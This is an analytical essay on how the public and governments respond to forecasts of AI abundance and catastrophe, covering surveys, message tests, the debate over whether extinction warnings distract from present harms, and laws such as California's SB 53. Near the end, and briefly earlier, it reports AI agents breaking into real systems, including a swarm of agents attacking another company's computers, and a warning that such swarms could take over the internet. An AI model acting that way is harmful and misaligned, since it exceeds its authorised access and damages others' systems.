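The public believes forecasts that AI will bring medical breakthroughs much more readily than other forecasts of abundance. In 2024, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked a random sample of Swedes whether AI would lead to various outcomes, and 1,026 people (about a quarter of those invited) replied. Of these, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years. Only 40.3% expected a major improvement in living standards, about the same share as expected a major rise in unemployment (40.9%). A third (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, more than the 28.4% who expected machines that could do every type of job as well as people. This is odd because a superintelligence should be able to do most jobs easily, and it suggests that some respondents judged each scenario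 separately.

The same people often feel both hope and fear about AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped their Swedish respondents by pattern of answers and found that 42% were ambivalent. About 81% of this group expected medical breakthroughs and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews that an AI system held with Claude users around the world, describes hope and alarm as tensions within each person, not as the views of opposing camps. Claude users who volunteer for an interview aren't typical of the public, but the Swedish sample shows the same mixture.

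Medicine also comes first among Americans' hopes for AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48% put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes, compared with 36% for helping people with disabilities. Job loss was the most common fear, held by 64%. Few Americans would trust AI alone to read a medical scan, even if it had proved more accurate than people. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 3% would rely on the AI alone in that case, while 81% wanted a human involved as well.

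People who build AI expect much more of it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, who answered mostly the same questions in August (Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI can do today. But on average, employed Americans thought AI could do 28% of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic staff said 75%.

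Among both the staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues concluded that the groups disagree because they have had different experiences of AI, not because they hold different theories of the labour market. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. When the researchers ran everyone's answers through Anthropic's economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. Even the public's figure is about twice the usual rate, so their answers also imply considerable abundance if the model is right.

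Experience is only one possible explanation. People who expect a great deal from AI are more likely to apply to AI companies. Employees usually own shares in the company, and they see models before the public does.

### Distrusting the speaker and believing the warning

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. These views seem contradictory because many of the loudest warnings come from those same leaders.

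Many people seem to think AI leaders are honest about the technology's dangers but unfit to handle them. In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, as Serazio and others charge. Distrust may add to the fear, since a dangerous technology is more worrying in careless hands. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

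People can also believe in the danger without having heard about it from a chief executive. Hinton and Coxon both left their companies, films have shown machines turning on humans for decades, and in 2026 news outlets reported AI agents breaking into real systems.

The policies people support follow from this combination. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trust independent experts. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A company that warns of extinction in order to be trusted with the technology seems to be persuading people of the danger but failing to gain their trust.

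Polls can't show whether the same warning would be more convincing from someone else. That would take an experiment that gives randomly chosen groups an identical text and changes only the name and job of its source. No published experiment on AI extinction warnings appears to have done this. The nearest is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. These included a text by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as the baseline, a news article that didn't mention extinction. The texts differed in both argument and author, so either could explain a stronger reaction to one of them. The participants were also experts, who may respond to a name quite differently from the public.

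### Why a likely extinction ranks so low

The Argument's poll gives the clearest measure of the gap between believing AI is dangerous and treating it as a political priority. Voters who thought extinction by AI likely were hardly more likely than others to name AI as one of their two top issues. The poll found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so without naming AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. About 4% of voters named AI without thinking extinction likely, or one in eighteen of the remaining 73%. The published figures are rounded, so there could easily be no real difference between the two groups.

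The Argument's headline, that these voters "don't care", is too harsh. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose prices and health care and still care a great deal about a third, especially when the question about extinction gives no date. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a pressing issue for voters in the same way.

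Voters who do care may also see no useful way to act, because those who want AI under firm control can't easily tell which candidate to support. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% think neither party can do a good job.

People have begun to act on AI where the issue is visible and local, as it is with data centres. Residents can object to a particular data centre at a planning hearing without having any view on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) that data centres had taken a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes AI developers as worried that the public dislikes AI and "despises data centers".

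### Which messages might make people act

Campaigners have tested which warnings are most likely to move people from concern to action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. A message scores above zero if respondents chose it as the most likely to make them act more often than as the least likely.

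Jobs scored highest, followed by the three messages about children, which had similar scores. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, it ranked fourth of six.

This method forces people to choose, so respondents can't call everything important, but it measures only relative strength. One theme has to finish last even if all six would motivate many people to protest. The scores don't show how many people a message about extinction would move on its own, and nobody in the study took an action such as signing a petition. With only three messages per theme, one odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

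The researchers have a stake in the result. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI risk, and the others work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in research in June 2025, and they recommend building a movement on them. But they also accept the case for extinction risk and write that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. This makes the finding more believable. They hope that laws prompted by nearer harms, such as compulsory testing before release, will also protect against catastrophe, but they admit that campaigns might produce only parental controls.

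Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. All three come from research on other subjects, and the team says it has no direct evidence that they affect how people respond to AI warnings.

Part of the paper is out of date after the surge of attention in September 2026. It said there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but YouGov's figures for liberals now contradict this. It also argued that high-profile warnings had failed to engage the public. That is harder to argue after Coxon's thread, although a resignation and a week of news coverage were among the features of Coxon's warning that a line in a survey cannot reproduce.

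The ranking of messages has held up better. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could give both the top rating, so this doesn't show which they would put first. Polls in 2025 had also found similar levels of concern about losing control of AI (about 60%) and about its effect on jobs (57%), yet the jobs messages won easily when people had to choose. The Argument's 6% dates from before the surge, and asking the same question again would show whether the attention has made the issue more salient. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a warning of extinction can attract an enormous audience, but jobs and children remain better subjects for a petition. The message test doesn't settle whether talk of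 extinction makes people care less about jobs, which other experiments have examined directly.

### An hour of argument and six minutes of writing

Hearing the argument at length may change more minds than a single sentence does. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then faced about 35 minutes of questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and another 13 minutes with the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event for the probability that AI will cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

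The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that rise owes a lot to the answer format. People chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, whereas two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People reported their prior knowledge only after the talk, so the talk may have affected how they rated themselves.

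There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their starting median of 50% was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some people may have raised their answers because they thought the speaker, who is one of the study's two authors, expected it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. The survey is fair evidence that an hour of argument can change interested newcomers' views in the short run. It is unknown whether they still held those views a month later or acted on them. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so salience wasn't the obstacle in this room, at least by their own account. In a national poll in 2023, 70% of voters had agreed with the same sentence, which is hard to reconcile with The Argument's 6% unless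 people readily agree that something is a priority.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on how to make people feel close to a risk they have never experienced. Participants told an AI system about their lives and then wrote a story with it in which a policy failure affected them personally. The first experiment had 1,007 people. Its stories took about six minutes to write and described waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The second had 894 people, and its stories described a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. One comparison group read a professionally written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

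In both experiments, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the professional story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A gain of that size would move an average person to about the 64th percentile. The effect on policy views was less consistent. Compared with those who read the professional story, people who wrote a personal one were 0.54 standard deviations more supportive of protecting satellites, but only 0.16 more supportive of science funding. Their support for science funding was also not significantly higher than that of people who had written about something unrelated. As at Harvard, people who knew little about the subject tended to change more.

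These results give some support to the idea that people feel little about abstract risks because they can't picture themselves in them, but they also show that feeling closer to a risk doesn't always change what people want done. Neither experiment was about AI risk, and neither measured action. Extinction would also be hard to study with this method, because participants can imagine living through a satellite failure and missing a train, but they wouldn't survive the end of humanity to experience its effects. A story about losing a job to AI wouldn't have this problem, which may be one more reason why jobs did so well in the message test.

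## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction by AI reduces attention to the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, false information, surveillance and lost jobs. It could be true of individuals, the press or institutions. A person who reads about extinction might worry less about bias. Editors might run stories about superintelligence instead of stories about wrongful arrests. Ministers, regulators and charitable foundations might spend time and money on a distant catastrophe they would otherwise spend on present problems. We can infer little about one level from evidence about another, because people can worry about both kinds of harm at once even though a committee must divide its time between them.

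### The case that warnings distract

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial ended by calling stories of existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive", as quoted in *Nature and the Machines*, a reply by Price and Connelly (2023). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises the editorial's argument that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race to build them, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the rules should be.

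The fullest case that extinction warnings distract from present harms is Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. They list harms that were already occurring, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that company laboratories publish research on imaginary dangers, officials read it, and regulation follows the research. Their example is a 2023 White House meeting at which AI companies made voluntary promises about "the most significant sources of AI risks", a phrase they took as a hint at the apocalypse. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made the same argument to the BBC in May 2026, saying that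 companies draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers by pointing to AI's supposed power.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues more generally that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so one dramatic subject can crowd out the rest. This is plausible, but it doesn't show which subjects lose attention. Extinction warnings might draw attention away from bias in AI, or from unrelated subjects such as taxes and football. They might also bring new attention to AI as a whole, including bias.

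Hanna and Bender's second premise is that the danger of extinction is a fantasy. If they are right, any time spent on it is wasted, even if nobody would have spent that time on bias. If the danger is real, moving some time to it could be sensible. They dismissed it partly because they believed language models cannot reason, which is hard to maintain now that AI systems solve open problems in mathematics. But better reasoning doesn't necessarily make AI a threat to humanity, and the harms they list are real whatever the chance of extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, accepted both kinds of danger and wanted people to discuss both.

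### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence concerns individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans.

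Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style. Each participant saw five headlines on one topic, either existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, except in a control group, which saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment participants instead rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be if they happened. In the last experiment, participants rated all three.

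The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The P value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
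|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was less clear when the third study used a ten-point scale (+0.31, adjusted P = 0.25). They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms.

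Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the hypothesis. Its adjusted P value (0.051) just misses the usual threshold, but a better reason to discount it is that the larger third study did not replicate it. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall of 0.42. However, half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas people in the third study rated all of them. The headlines may therefore have distracted British readers, or lowered the ratings of certain harms, without affecting Americans' ratings overall.

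Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried" about AI's present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support the narrower claim that participants thought present harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them, as we would expect since some are already happening. But participants rated the impact of existential and present harms about equally. Few people can think biased software would matter as much as the end of humanity, so participants were probably not using the scale to compare the size of the harms.

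### What one set of headlines can't show

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, so the results don't show how repeated exposure would affect people. Someone who sees such headlines every week for a year might become more anxious, or bored, or convinced that nothing else about AI matters.

Ratings can also miss a shift in attention because they can all go up together. A person who gives extinction and bias the same high score may still read only one article about AI that evening. The message test made people choose between themes, and extinction came last, but the test did not measure whether reading about extinction changes that choice.

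The control group read no headlines, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of adding extinction stories, whereas critics fear that these stories replace others. Comparing readers of the existential headlines with readers of the present-harm headlines would better address this concern, but the experiment would still not capture how editors choose stories or how ministers set budgets. Officials respond to lobbyists, colleagues and events as well as to voters, so extinction warnings could change what a government funds without changing the average voter's mind.

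### What the news covers

Academic ethicists quoted in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* accuse technology leaders and celebrities of "monopolizing global discourse" about AI, and blame the reporters who give them space. Counts of news coverage don't support the word "monopolizing". In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of AI's negative effects from 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the effects into six categories. Societal risks were the largest, at 50.6%, and existential risks were fifth, at 7.24%.

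American coverage looks similar. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that 21.6% of articles in left-leaning outlets and 20.8% in right-leaning ones reported on misinformation. The category closest to loss of control, the safety and failures of AI systems, was among the least covered.

These shares show that extinction did not dominate the news, but they can't show whether it displaced coverage of other subjects. Suppose a newspaper runs 90 articles on present harms and 10 on extinction one year, then 105 and 45 the next. The share on present harms falls from 90% to 70%, even though the newspaper runs 15 more articles about them. Conversely, extinction articles may make up only 7% of coverage, but all of them may have replaced investigations of biased software. To check for displacement, researchers would need monthly counts of articles on each subject before and after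 a burst of warnings.

The sample also has gaps. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only about 26% of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item on an inside page. The study period ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation, so it excludes the largest burst of extinction coverage so far.

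### Where governments and funders put their time and money

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI prioritized speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap". To fill it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, including discrimination and misinformation. The review is good evidence that present harms are numerous and well studied, and the size of the literature suggests that researchers, at least, had not been distracted. But the review did not measure how governments divided their time.

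The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee considered it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. It still told the government to keep watching for existential risks, and it wanted urgent work on smaller catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than a thousand people.

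The committee traced how British policy changed during 2023. In April the government put £100 million into a taskforce meant to build up the country's AI capabilities and encourage safe adoption. In June it announced the safety summit. In July it disbanded its AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI, and in September it disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade, and had handed its work on public services and national capabilities back to the ministry. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

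This is the strongest institutional evidence for the distraction hypothesis, because one set of advisers left as another arrived. The government disputed that reading. Its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, said the work had stayed balanced even though the rhetoric had changed, and the minister, Viscount Camrose, said he had needed more agile advice than the old bodies could give. The committee listed continuing work on other problems, including a £400,000 competition on fairness in AI. The institute's remit also covered nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, so its money was not all for preventing extinction. The committee's complaint was only partly about present harms, since much of it concerned neglected commercial opportunity.

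The committee's sources for the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms included written evidence from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen opposes any slowing of AI, whereas Hanna and Bender want much stricter control of the industry. Both sides can use this argument against extinction warnings, so a politician can accept it without committing to act on bias or surveillance.

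### Evidence that attention to present harms survived

*Examining Popular Arguments* found the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms "largely unsupported". Its government examples include President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job losses after months of warnings about extinction. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller systems that might do as much damage. The paper accepts that Britain's summit emphasised existential risk, but compares it to a climate summit, which naturally deals with global warming rather than local air pollution. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, but readers can check these examples.

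The paper also cites continued funding for groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may already have been considering this one when the statement appeared.

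Search data weakly support the same conclusion. The paper relies here on a 2023 analysis of how Google searches for 14 topics, campaigners and organisations concerned with present harms changed with searches for existential risk. For ten of the 14, the analysis found no effect distinguishable from zero. Searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League went up, while those for copyright and "AI ethics" went down. The estimates hold only if nothing outside the model affected both kinds of search, but new products and lawsuits probably did.

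None of this evidence shows how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction warnings. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a month on bias before a wave of warnings and 12 afterwards, while a similar committee that heard no warnings goes from 10 hours to 15. The warnings may have kept the first committee from spending another three hours a month on bias. Interest in every aspect of AI grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so attention to present harms could have risen even if the warnings drew some of it away.

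Work on extinction risk and work on present harms may also help each other. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had seen people concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics benefit from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. That is one informed observer's judgment of a few cases. *Examining Popular Arguments* describes a conflict that would remain even with goodwill on both sides, since money spent on removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) still treated the effects on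 institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

### A study that could settle it

To test whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, researchers would have to find out what the same institutions would have done without the warnings. One way is to offer several hundred legislators' offices, at random, a briefing on extinction risk, a briefing on present harms, both or neither, and then count each office's questions, amendments and hearing hours on each subject for a year. If offices that received only the extinction briefing did less about present harms than offices that received nothing, the warnings would be drawing legislators' attention away from those harms; if they did more, the warnings would be increasing it. The people sorting the records shouldn't know which briefing an office had received, and they would need a rule for cases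 that belong under both subjects, such as an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers.

Briefings are much milder than a warning seen 100 million times. Researchers could study a warning on that scale by using differences in local news coverage. Coxon's resignation will have received less coverage in places where a flood, a local scandal or another event with no direct connection to AI filled the papers that week. Comparing regulators and legislatures in those places with similar ones elsewhere, before and after September 8, 2026, would give a fair estimate of how the warning affected work on bias, privacy and jobs. Hearing schedules might show an effect within months. Budgets and foundation grants change more slowly, so the researchers would have to follow them for two or three years.

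## How the forecasts have entered government decisions

Forecasts about AI can affect governments in four ways. A forecast can lead ministers to discuss a danger they would otherwise have ignored. It can supply the reason for a rule. It can speed up a race between countries by persuading leaders that the first to build advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage. And if it seems to have failed, opponents of regulation can point to it. Speeches and laws show which forecasts politicians used, but not whether the forecasts changed any decision, because a politician can quote a warning to justify something already planned.

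### From one sentence to Bletchley Park

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Price (2024) notes in *Big bang, low bar* that people had by then discussed existential risk from AI in the White House, at 10 Downing Street and at the president's lectern in the European Parliament. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement out in her State of the Union speech that September. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted it on October 26 in his main speech before the summit, though he added that people need not lose sleep over the risk yet.

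Leaders therefore took their wording from the statement, but it was not the only reason they took up the subject. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on May 24, 2023, six days before the statement came out, and his office's account of the meeting already listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. He also had an economic reason to hold a summit, since he told a London technology conference in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. The statement probably made a summit easier to justify, but there is no good evidence that the summit depended on it.

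The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They did not mention extinction. They listed bias and privacy among the other problems to address, and they promised to cooperate on research and testing but accepted no binding limits.

The subject later slipped from the top of the agenda. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, points to American statements at the February 2025 Paris summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and to the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

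### Catastrophe as the reason for a law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Although that definition did not mention extinction, Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, objected that the bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and neglected present ones such as discrimination.

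Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security. He wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed the bill, but the veto message can't show how much their lobbying influenced his decision.

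Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They reported in June 2025 that, since their draft in March, evidence had grown of AI's potential to help novices build weapons and of problems with control. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. This law makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require outside audits. Its opening findings include both the forecast that AI could bring advances in medicine and other fields and the forecast that, without precautions, it could pose catastrophic risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

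SB 53 is the clearest example of a rule based on a forecast of catastrophe, because legislators wrote that reason into the law. But the catastrophe is far smaller than the one Hubinger or Yudkowsky fears. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A legislator who did not believe AI could cause human extinction could still have voted for it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

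### Dates and promised plenty as reasons to hurry

In May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the European Union's budget that officials negotiating the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it "already next year". She used the new date to argue for a budget flexible enough to respond to rapid change.

Dozens of scientists signed an open letter that November asking her to retract the claim. The Commission's response to a request for its evidence had shown that the claim relied partly on public statements by the heads of American technology companies, including Amodei and Altman, and the scientists objected that these were marketing rather than science. They had a good point about the sources, since an official forecast should rest on more than the word of people selling the product. But the forecast has held up better than they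 expected. AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, which should count as approaching human reasoning, although she never defined the phrase.

The claim's effect on policy is less clear. Von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment in February 2025, three months before she gave the date, so the date can't have caused that plan. It may have helped her defend spending on AI.

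American officials have tied the promise of abundance more directly to a race. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI first. The Trump administration promised in the introduction to its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that winning the race would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, the plan depended on removing regulations that the White House thought were slowing AI, and its preamble quoted President Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. In June 2026, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the systems they use must be "robust, steerable, controllable".

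The case for racing depends on how bad it would be to come second. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 5% to 3% but raise the chance that a rival country wins from 20% to 30%. Racing is then the better choice only if losing would be more than a fifth as bad as the disaster. Few people would accept that losing is that bad if the disaster is human extinction. But if someone thinks the danger is imaginary, even a small harm from losing is reason enough to hurry, which helps explain why officials who want to race often dismiss the warnings too.

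### Failed predictions as an argument against rules

In August 2025, just after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In those narratives, he said, one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

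Sacks was right to check a real prediction against evidence, but he did it too early, because *AI 2027* had forecast the rapid acceleration for 2027. By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. Sacks's other observation, that several companies remain close to one another, is harder to dispute.

Trump made a different comparison on September 21, 2026, when he claimed that the people warning about AI were "the same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reproduces the post. He named no one who had made both predictions. The twelve-year figure comes from coverage of a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, and was roughly how long governments had to make deep emissions cuts if they wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C.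 As people repeated that conditional warning, it became a prediction of when everyone would die. The same thing happened to Coxon's warning within two days.

Politicians have used failed forecasts as an argument, but there is less evidence that the failures changed policy. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His stated reasons, American dominance and the burden of following fifty sets of rules, would have applied even if no one had ever predicted a catastrophe.

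### Autumn 2026

The sharpest dispute so far began on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Coxon resigned six weeks later, and on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

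ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports the two reasons Amodei's essay gave for slowing down. AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. This forecast is much easier to check than forecasts of extinction because it covers a much nearer period, ending in September 2027. Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth it and asked the government to help with "international coordination".

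Trump answered on September 14 with a series of posts. He called the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX", blamed a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called himself "the Hoax Buster" in a post quoted by RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the safety debate "in starkly personal terms". Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, so he accepted some government control of AI companies when he exercised it himself.

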